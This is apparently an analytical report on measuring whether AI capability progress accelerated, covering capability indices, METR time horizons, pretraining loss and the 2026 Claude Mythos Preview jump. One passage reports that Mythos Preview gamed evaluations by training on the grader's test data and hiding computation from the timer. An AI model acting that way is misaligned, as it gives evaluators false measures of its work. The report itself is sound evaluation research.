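With eight earlier releases, the average of 300 metrics must be 3.1 of its own standard deviations above the fitted trend to fall outside the 95 percent prediction interval. This requires a gain of about 1.4 standard deviations on every metric, nearly three times the gain in case A. Adding another 3,000 metrics with the same correlation would lower the required gain only from 1.40 to 1.39.

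A gain of about 0.9 standard deviations is detectable in one of 20 domains defined in advance, even after correcting for the 20 comparisons. This assumes that domains have no shocks of their own and that their contrasts vary by similar amounts. The analyst can then estimate the normal scatter from all 20 domains together, using 160 past contrasts, compared with eight past averages for the broad jump.

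## Looking for a break in a combined capability index

The tests described so far start from separate metrics. A capability index first combines the scores into a single number for each model, and the analyst then looks for a change in how fast that number rises. This replaces hundreds of tests with one, and an index can cover many years because new benchmarks replace old ones as they saturate. But a single number cannot show how many abilities produced a rise.

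The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the S-shaped formula given earlier, which predicts a score from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and steepness. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Four-fifths of the possible scores were missing, and the average model had about seven scores. The fit can still compare two models that share no benchmarks if other models' scores link them. It doesn't use release dates, so any bend in the trend comes from the scores.

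Epoch AI later rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One of Ho and colleagues' capability units is about 24 points on that scale, so their average pace of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues keep only the models that set a record on release. They fit two straight segments to these models' capabilities and use a computer to choose the breakpoint, the date at which the slope changes. The slope ratio is the slope after that date divided by the slope before it. They treat a ratio above 2 as an acceleration.

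### How often the search is wrong

Ho and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated histories, where they knew the true trend in capability. In a typical one, 600 models and 30 benchmarks appear over ten years, and each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Capability rises in a straight line with some random scatter until a chosen date, when it starts rising two, four or eight times as fast.

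With moderate scatter, the procedure detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Surprisingly, a fourfold acceleration took almost as long to detect as a twofold one. Scatter mattered much more. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

The procedure also produced many false alarms. When the pace never changed, it indicated an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the scatter and the period observed. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely after a real acceleration as under steady progress (1 divided by 0.38). In that case, an analyst who had put the chance of an acceleration at 20 percent would raise it to about 40 percent after an alarm.

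The likely reason is the short stretch of data. Suppose four record models come out a month apart, with a scatter of 0.05 units around the trend. The standard error of their slope is then 0.27 units a year, or half the normal pace. With thirteen monthly models, it would be 0.04. A search over possible breakpoints will often find a few recent models whose scores happen to rise steeply. Some of the quick detections in the simulations may have been due to this kind of luck, which would explain why larger accelerations were not detected much sooner.

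Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. They call their method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, which is designed to limit false alarms as data arrive. Epoch AI also points out that a real acceleration might build up gradually, with no single breakpoint.

None of the simulations tested whether the procedure can tell a general acceleration from one limited to certain capabilities. Ho and colleagues varied the breadth of the acceleration only by changing the share of models that sped up, which was 100 percent in the broad case and 25 percent in the narrow one (their appendix gives 10 percent). Each simulated model had only one capability, so a model that sped up did so on every benchmark. No simulation sped up only the coding benchmarks, for example, so the 38 percent rate doesn't include false alarms caused by that kind of acceleration.

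### The April 2024 break

On the real data, the procedure placed the breakpoint at April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to 16 ECI points a year. The slope ratio of 1.95 was just below Ho and colleagues' threshold of 2, so the change did not count as an acceleration.

Epoch AI nevertheless reported it as a 90 percent acceleration, and found a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. METR's researchers had suggested that the doubling time fell from seven months to four that year, which would be a 75 percent acceleration. Both measures show an acceleration in roughly the same year, but the estimates of its size differ.

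The April date is puzzling because OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September. A sudden jump in September could explain it. Epoch AI has since fitted separate lines to record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models, using data from 1 September 2026. The reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the others 6. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points.

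If the two segments of a fitted line have to meet, the line cannot show a jump, so it bends before the jump instead. Epoch AI's two lines, extended backwards, meet 4.7/(14 − 6) = 0.59 years before o1-mini, in February 2024. A jump in September followed by faster growth can therefore look like an acceleration that began in the spring, and anyone searching for the cause in April might be looking at the wrong time.

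### How narrow gains raise the index

Suppose a new training method adds one capability unit, nearly two years of normal progress, on 12 of the 38 benchmarks and nothing on the other 26. If the index weighted all benchmarks equally, it would rise by 12/38, or 0.32 units, which is seven months of normal progress. A chart of the index would look the same if every benchmark had gained 0.32 units.

A narrow acceleration can look like a general one in the same way. If progress on the 12 benchmarks became four times as fast while the other 26 kept their old pace, the slope of the index would rise by a factor of (26 + 4 × 12)/38 = 1.95. This matches the slope ratio measured for April 2024. The match doesn't prove that the break was narrow, but we can't rule that out from the index alone.

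The real index gives some benchmarks more weight than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and the coding problems of WeirdML. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML. ARC-AGI's curve is about 2.6 times as steep. If both benchmarks had the same scatter, an ARC-AGI score near 50 percent would provide about seven times (2.6 squared) as much information about capability as a WeirdML score near 50 percent. Scores near 0 or 100 percent provide almost no information.

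Missing scores can distort the index further. Suppose a new model has scores for only seven benchmarks, including five of the 12 that improved. An equally weighted average would then rise by 5/7, or 0.71 units, equivalent to nearly 16 months of progress.

Splitting a benchmark also changes its weight. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that if someone divides a benchmark into two similar halves, the fit counts it roughly twice. If all 12 improved benchmarks were split this way, they would make up 24 of 50, and the equal average would rise by 0.48 units instead of 0.32. Fitting the formula to individual questions would solve this problem, but many benchmarks publish only overall scores. Epoch AI did use individual questions for a separate mathematics index, described below. That index also accelerated, so double counting whole benchmarks can't explain every sign of a faster pace.

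Epoch AI has replaced the original least-squares fit with a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and steepness. Epoch publishes the average and a 90 percent credible interval for each AI model's capability. The new version also estimates each benchmark's scatter, so erratic benchmarks count for less. But it still treats the scatter on different benchmarks as independent. If a benchmark were split in two, the halves would count as separate evidence and the intervals would be too narrow.

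### What the residuals can reveal

Individual benchmark scores can help distinguish a narrow gain from a broad one. Suppose the previous model scored 50 percent on all 38 benchmarks, each with a steepness of 3 on Ho and colleagues' scale. After a one-unit gain on 12 of them, the new model scores 95 percent on those and still 50 percent on the rest. The single capability value that best fits these scores predicts 64 percent on every benchmark, so the model scores 31 points above the prediction on 12 benchmarks and 14 points below it on 26. If a broad gain had produced the same index value, scores would be close to 64 percent on all 38.

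(The index rises by only 0.20 units here, less than the equal average of 0.32, because the improved scores are running into the ceiling of 100 percent.)

Ho and colleagues found similar patterns in real scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its index value predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests models on images of places, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. This matches "Claudiness", the second component that Burnham of Epoch AI found in benchmark scores. A jump confined to coding would move that component sharply, while a broad jump would mainly move the first component, which is general.

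Residuals are less helpful if every developer improves at the same skills at once. The fit estimates benchmark properties and model capabilities together, so it can account for a shared leap in coding by giving the coding benchmarks steeper slopes. The residuals then shrink even though the gain was narrow.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers had inflated the index by concentrating on well-known benchmarks. They compared two groups of recent benchmarks: nine for which at least one leading developer had published a score, and ten for which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences that large, with an average p-value of 0.22. This result is mildly reassuring, but a test with 19 benchmarks could miss a moderate effect. Developers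 can also train for a skill, such as coding, that benchmarks in both groups require.

In another check, Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, each time dropping benchmarks at random. The yearly pace stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95 percent of the refits. But random removal rarely takes out all the coding benchmarks or all the mathematics benchmarks at once, so the pace could still depend heavily on one of those fields.

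### Eight curves scored on later data

A search for one breakpoint can miss other kinds of acceleration. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can jump, change slope or both |
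| Piecewise line | A straight line, with a breakpoint if the data justify one | Can change at one date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises very slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises steadily, at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

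More flexible curves tend to fit past data better even when they are wrong, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, used it to predict the later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Its main measure, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One filled in values between record-setting releases, because more frequent releases can otherwise make progress look faster.

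Three metrics accelerated, and two separate lines predicted them best. Several of the other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, so the results don't give a precise growth rate. A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2. The three accelerating metrics all draw mainly on mathematics and programming, so the result is compatible with the example in which 12 of 38 benchmarks speed up.

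Predicting later data is a much better test than the original breakpoint search, but the winning curve had an advantage because researchers knew from experience that reasoning models had brought large gains and used that knowledge to decide where to divide the data. The choice of curves also favoured acceleration, since only the two separate lines and the piecewise line could slow down, and none of the eight could level off gradually.

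### The case for a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve was fitted to the horizons themselves instead of their logarithms. Its inflection point, after which growth slows, is 6 June 2025. On this curve, progress had already begun to level off when the paper was published in February 2026.

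The S-shaped curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to minimize that error, while METR minimized the error in the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they judged both curves on the data used to fit them. Squared errors in the horizons also depend mostly on the few longest ones.

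Their more detailed model multiplies the contributions of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is the model's ability without reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. Base and reasoning each follow their own S-shaped curve, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for base and June 2026 for reasoning.

Ge and colleagues also analyse a simpler version to show how a series of such curves can look exponential for years. Suppose capability is the product of k S-shaped curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Its percentage growth rate at time x is proportional to

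Σ [ 1 − σ(x − iα) ]

where the sum runs from i = 1 to k and α is the spacing. Each term is close to 1 before its technology matures and close to 0 afterwards, so the sum roughly counts the technologies that still have room to grow. Once the last one matures, growth stops unless someone adds another. Ge and colleagues accept that past data can't determine whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning will come.

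Later results count against their simple S-shaped curve, which levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released more than five months after the inflection point, was 4 hours 49 minutes, so a curve passing near that estimate would level off below ten hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released less than three months after Opus 4.5, was about 12 hours, although the interval extended down to 5.3 hours.

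The two-technology model is harder to reject because its forecast hardly differs from METR's until July 2026. METR reported in November that some abilities were still improving exponentially, which is evidence against a sudden plateau. But by then the forecasts had differed for only a few months, and METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models well.

### When two measures share a distortion

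The ECI and METR's time horizons both accelerated in 2024, but this may be weaker evidence of a general change than it seems, because the two are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that the index accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. If something other than ability made one of them accelerate, it could easily have affected the other too.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a shared distortion could explain the 2024 acceleration. No known scale for AI ability guarantees that each extra point represents the same improvement. In the ECI, the size of a point depends on the assumption that scores on all benchmarks follow S-shaped curves that differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores can rank models but can't show how far apart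 they are. Designers also aim new benchmarks at current and near-future models, so a change in the benchmarks they build could make several measures rise faster at the same time.

The objection is serious because stretching the scale can create or remove an acceleration. If each point above 130 represented only 43 percent as much ability as a point below it, then 14 points a year above 130 would equal 6 points a year below, and the pace would not have changed. Ho and colleagues tried a different curve, a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and it predicted scores about as well as the original, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right. They did not report testing whether the 2024 break also appears with the new curve.

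One comparison avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the models, which stretching the scale would not change. In Epoch AI's September data, o1-mini, from September 2024, scored 136.6. No model that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning beat that score until GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 in February 2025. Reasoning had therefore put OpenAI about five and a half months ahead of the non-reasoning frontier. The order of these two models is uncertain because their 90 percent intervals mostly overlap. But OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, well above any non-reasoning model on the list.

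This is good evidence of a jump in the abilities the benchmarks test. It doesn't show that the pace stayed faster afterwards, because there are no non-reasoning models in the higher part of the scale to compare against.

### How much of the break was OpenAI's

A chart of record-setting models can also make one company's history look like an industry trend. Of the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records up to mid-August 2026, ten were OpenAI's, two were Google's and one was Anthropic's. Epoch AI's September data can be used to track each company separately, using the best model it had released by each date.

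| Developer | Best ECI by 1 August 2023 | By 1 September 2024 | By 15 August 2026 | Points a year, first period | Points a year, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126.2 | 129.1 | 161.7 | 2.6 | 16.7 |
| Anthropic | 119.5 | 130.0 | 162.5 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| Google | 114.7 | 127.2 | 157.1 | 11.5 | 15.3 |

OpenAI's pace rose more than sixfold, Anthropic's by a factor of 1.7 and Google's by 1.3, but these sizes depend heavily on the dates. If the middle date is 1 November 2024, o1-mini falls in the first period and OpenAI's ratio drops to 1.7, still the largest of the three. Anthropic's drops to 1.3, and Google's acceleration disappears.

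Part of the difference comes from where the companies started. OpenAI was ahead in 2023 and did not improve much on GPT-4 until the reasoning models, while Anthropic and Google were catching up. Their fast gains in the first period could hide a later acceleration. The early scores are also uncertain. For example, the 90 percent interval for Google's PaLM 2-L runs from 106 to 127. The abrupt change in 2024 seems to have been mainly OpenAI's, but by 2026 all three companies had averaged 15 to 17 points a year for nearly two years.

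### Pretraining loss as a broad measure

Researchers can look for a general change without choosing benchmarks by tracking pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Ordinary text covers almost every subject, so a broad improvement in pretraining should lower the loss, while one newly learned skill would barely change it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's loss figures the month before.

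*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines those figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until a breakpoint in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The ratio of the slopes is 7.1, far above the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues used, though the later slope again comes from a short period. OpenAI measured the loss on held-out data from its own codebase, a much narrower sample than text in general.

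The loss and the ECI broke at different times. The ECI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, but OpenAI's loss shows no break that year. After February 2026, the ECI shows no obvious break. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, when Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at 162.0. The line reaches about 166 if extended to September, which is where Lee put GPT-6 Astra.

Much of the mismatch comes from reinforcement learning, which can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss. Kaplan compared loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI that adds many internal benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists approximate figures for four OpenAI models.

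| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The AECI rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly moved. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the AECI. Anthropic's models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

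These figures make it unlikely that the 2024 break came from a broad improvement in pretraining. The gains may still have been broad, since reinforcement learning can also teach a model habits that help with many tasks, such as checking its work, and loss cannot measure how many tasks those habits help with.

Loss has other weaknesses as a measure. According to oaoage, Anthropic warns that developers can shift it by changing how they train a model or format the test. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels.

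A sharp fall in loss together with a sharp rise in a capability index would be stronger evidence of a broad jump than either alone. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's figures, reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a sharp fall in loss and an overall capability score well above that of Fable 5.2. Outsiders cannot yet test that model on tasks Anthropic did not choose.

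## The Claude Mythos Preview jump of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it considered too good at attacking software to release to the public. It gave access only to organizations that maintain important software, through a programme named Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix their own weaknesses first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the collection of test results that came with the model, reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then. On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of trend. Outside analysts using other measures found results ranging from no jump to a lead of seven months.

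### The gains Anthropic reported

Some of the tests were AI research tasks that a program can grade. The table gives the results for Mythos Preview and the two leading models before it.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 16.5 times | 34 times | 51.9 times |
| Training a four-legged robot, highest score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
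| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 69% | 66% | 77% |
| Forecasting a time series, error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Internal suite of research tasks | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

Mythos Preview improved on all five tasks, whereas Opus 4.6 had improved on three and got worse on two. Each release came about two months after the one before, so this looks like an unusually large step. But one earlier step doesn't establish a trend, and all five tasks come from one field. On the first task, Mythos Preview's gain was proportionally smaller than Opus 4.6's, at 1.5-fold against 2.1-fold.

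To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic reran Opus 4.6 without a bug that had limited models to a fifth of their context window. Mythos Preview cheated in two new ways. In the forecasting task it found the grader's test data and trained on them, and in the first task it moved the computation to where the timer did not count it. Anthropic excluded runs that failed its validation checks, and people reviewed the best-scoring runs by hand.

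Anthropic's checks for leaked questions cover a few public benchmarks, including the programming benchmark SWE-bench and the image-understanding tests CharXiv Reasoning and MMMU-Pro. Most of the AECI comes from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Private questions are less likely to leak onto the internet, but a company that tracks its progress on them may end up training for the same skills.

The security results were the most dramatic. Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, on every attempt. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 83 percent, compared with 67 percent for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI has since used a revised score of 74 percent for Opus 4.6, which cuts the gain from 16 points to 9 if Mythos Preview's score stands.

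Another test measured how well models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had previously done this only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made the task into a benchmark with five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes, and Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. However, almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from, so the 250 attempts were far from 250 independent tests. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. In all, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably.

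### An index built mostly from private tests

Anthropic fits the AECI with the same S-shaped formula as the public index. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks connect Epoch AI's data to Anthropic's, so scores on one index don't carry over to the other. For example, *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) reports an AECI score of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, while a commenter there gives its public score as 173.

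The trend lines are also based on different models. Epoch AI draws its line through record-setting models from every developer. Anthropic uses only its own models, counts each one's score at its best setting, and leaves out any that scored below an earlier one. A Claude model can therefore jump above Anthropic's line just by matching a level that a rival has already reached.

The AECI score for Mythos Preview is especially uncertain because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for the model, so a few hard ones largely determined the score. When a model scores 95 percent on a benchmark, an error of one point shifts the capability estimate about five times as far as the same error would at 50 percent.

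Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and found that the error bars for Mythos Preview were "quite large". It named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could have given the model's strengths more or less weight. Anthropic described the acceleration as relatively stable when it left out whole families of benchmarks, but elsewhere wrote that the size of the acceleration "varies significantly" with changes in data and method. The direction of the change seems to have been more robust than its size.

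### Why the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28

Anthropic calculated the slope ratio with a breakpoint at each of the three releases before Mythos Preview. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

The second ratio mostly expresses a single jump as a yearly rate, because only one model came after the breakpoint. The ratio therefore depends heavily on when the company announced that model. Suppose the model scored 8 points more than its predecessor and arrived two months later. That is 48 points a year, or 3.5 times an old pace of 13.6. If the company had announced the same model two months after that, the pace would have been 24 points a year and the ratio 1.8.

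Mythos Preview's distance above the earlier trend line is easier to interpret. Anthropic reported it in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview. A line through the eight leading Claude models up to Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At that rate, a gain of 5.8 points takes 0.43 years, or about five months.

With eight earlier models, 5.8 points falls outside the 95 percent prediction interval only if the usual scatter is below about 1.9 points. Kaplan's later scores for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet (130, 133 and 140) suggest that the scatter is close to that limit. Those models came out four months apart, and the middle one scored 2 points below the midpoint of its neighbours, which is what a scatter of one or two points would produce.

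The result is weakened further because the interval assumes that the new score is as precise as the old ones, and it was less precise. Anthropic also introduced the slope ratio with this model, after early signs in training that it would be unusually capable, so nobody had fixed the test in advance. In April, chance was unlikely to explain the whole jump, but the AECI alone could not rule it out.

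### Measurements by outsiders

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index like the ECI. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Some people had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at hacking. Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Many of the benchmarks in the first comparisons were also nearly saturated. The gap became clear on newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether models can turn known flaws into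 working attacks.

The advance was narrower than "security" suggests, because most of the index measures exploiting flaws, which is a different skill from finding them. To assess progress in finding flaws, Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organizations disclosed. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so much of the increase may have come from searching harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model mainly improved by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws mattered.

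METR's measurement is too imprecise to show how large the general jump was. METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 had been about 12 hours. At the long-run pace of one doubling every six to seven months, a model released two months later should reach about 15 hours, and one that was also five months ahead of that pace should reach about 25. Both figures are well inside the interval. METR also tested an early checkpoint, as it noted when testing the next model in the family (METR, 2026), so its estimate may miss part of the final improvement.

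The writer Ramez Naam reached the most sceptical result. Naam used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's AECI scores to the public ECI scale and concluded that Mythos Preview was on trend on that scale. The conversion may contain errors, because the converted score for at least one older model, Claude 3 Opus, did not match its public score. Even without errors, changing the scale should not remove a jump. If every AECI point were worth 0.8 public points, the jump and the yearly pace would both shrink by a fifth, so the model would still be five months ahead of trend.

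A different comparison could explain Naam's result. Anthropic's models had usually trailed the best models on the public index, so a jump above the company's own trend could have put Mythos Preview near the industry trend.

### A smaller model that stayed on trend

The best evidence about the cause comes from Opus 4.7. It scored only 1.0 points above the trend line, which put it less than a month ahead, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the same line. Both models came from Anthropic in the same month, and the company scored both on its own benchmarks. If a more lenient grader or a better set of tools had produced the jump, Opus 4.7's score should have jumped too.

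The most obvious difference between Mythos Preview and the smaller model is size. According to leaked material, Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of Claude models, larger than the Opus tier. Moving to larger models gives a company a one-off gain, after which progress could continue at the old pace. A gain from size would explain why the smaller model stayed on trend. It would also make the jump fairly broad, since extra size usually helps with many kinds of task.

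Some less impressive explanations remain possible despite the size of the jump. Larger models remember more of their training data, so leaked test questions could have helped Mythos Preview more than Opus 4.7. Outsiders also don't know how much computing power went into either model, and Kaplan wrote in December that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high.

Catching up with rivals would explain why the jump looks smaller on an industry-wide chart, but not why Anthropic improved so quickly. It can also make the industry appear to accelerate when no single company has sped up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

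A focus on programming, a usual strength of Claude models, is harder to assess as an explanation. If the internal benchmarks favour agentic programming, an improvement in that skill would raise the AECI more than it raised general ability. Opus 4.7 weakens this explanation somewhat, since Anthropic presumably wanted it to be good at programming too. Scores on individual benchmarks could settle the matter, but most are private.

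### Whether AI had sped up the research

Another possibility was that Anthropic's own models had begun to speed up its research. The company's safety policy set a threshold for such a speedup, which AI would cross by compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the researchers behind the advances it could identify, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic would not publish the details, so outsiders can't check this. It also pointed out that any help must have come from earlier models, since Mythos Preview could not have contributed to most of its own development. In the first weeks, staff claimed that the new model had made major research contributions, but these turned out to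 be real but smaller or different from what staff had first thought.

The fourth argument drew on an internal survey in which technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, because research also needs computing power to test ideas and train the final model.

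The result depends on how far extra labour can make up for limited computing power. Suppose that a share s of normal progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. If researchers become L times as productive, and progress on algorithms speeds up by L to the power e, then

overall pace = (1 − s) + s × Lᵉ

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which e is 0.5, and assumes that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, which puts s between a half and two-thirds. A fourfold uplift would then make overall progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. If a doubling instead takes a 40-fold uplift, as Anthropic's estimate implies, e is only 0.25 to 0.3 and the same fourfold uplift makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Both results are below the threshold, but on Cotra's assumptions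 a moderately better AI model would cross it.

### Seven months later

In April, the figures were consistent with several futures, which we can now compare with the scores of later models. The table starts from Mythos Preview's score of about 161, read off Anthropic's chart.

| Possibility in April 2026 | Pace afterwards, AECI points a year | Predicted AECI in early November |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with a return to the old line | 13.6 | 163 |
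| A one-off jump | 13.6 | 169 |
| An acceleration since Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | 178 |
| An acceleration since Opus 4.6 | 67.4 | 200 |

Anthropic's November models scored 177.1 (Mythos 5.2) and 179.4 (Fable 5.2), according to Lifland and a commenter in the same thread. A forecast that continues the acceleration since Opus 4.5 comes close to these scores, while the other forecasts are off by 8 points or more. The comparison is approximate, because Anthropic may have changed the benchmarks or their weights since April, and the commenter suspects that the two November scores come from slightly different versions of the index. But if the models had actually returned to the old trend line, a change in weights would have to be large to produce the gap of 14 to 16 points.

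The releases in between were less dramatic. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, though the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its ability. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased model as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but said the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That model was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, though Mowshowitz suspects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this understates the improvement. We would expect these results if the larger model tier brought a one-off jump, with steady but faster progress around it.

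These later models are not all independent evidence. Another commenter in the thread infers from Anthropic's published loss curve that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 share an original training run. If so, any luck in that run carried over to Mythos 5. Opus models are better evidence, because they were on the old trend in April and have risen quickly since.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October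 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The published evidence for the jump is the AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is close to 1.86, the lowest ratio Anthropic published in April, and far from the highest. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

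When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would mean that the company's progress since then looks faster than it was and that the estimated acceleration is too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case comparing Anthropic with them underrates its progress.

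*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, since AI could have contributed little to the April jump and much more to later progress.

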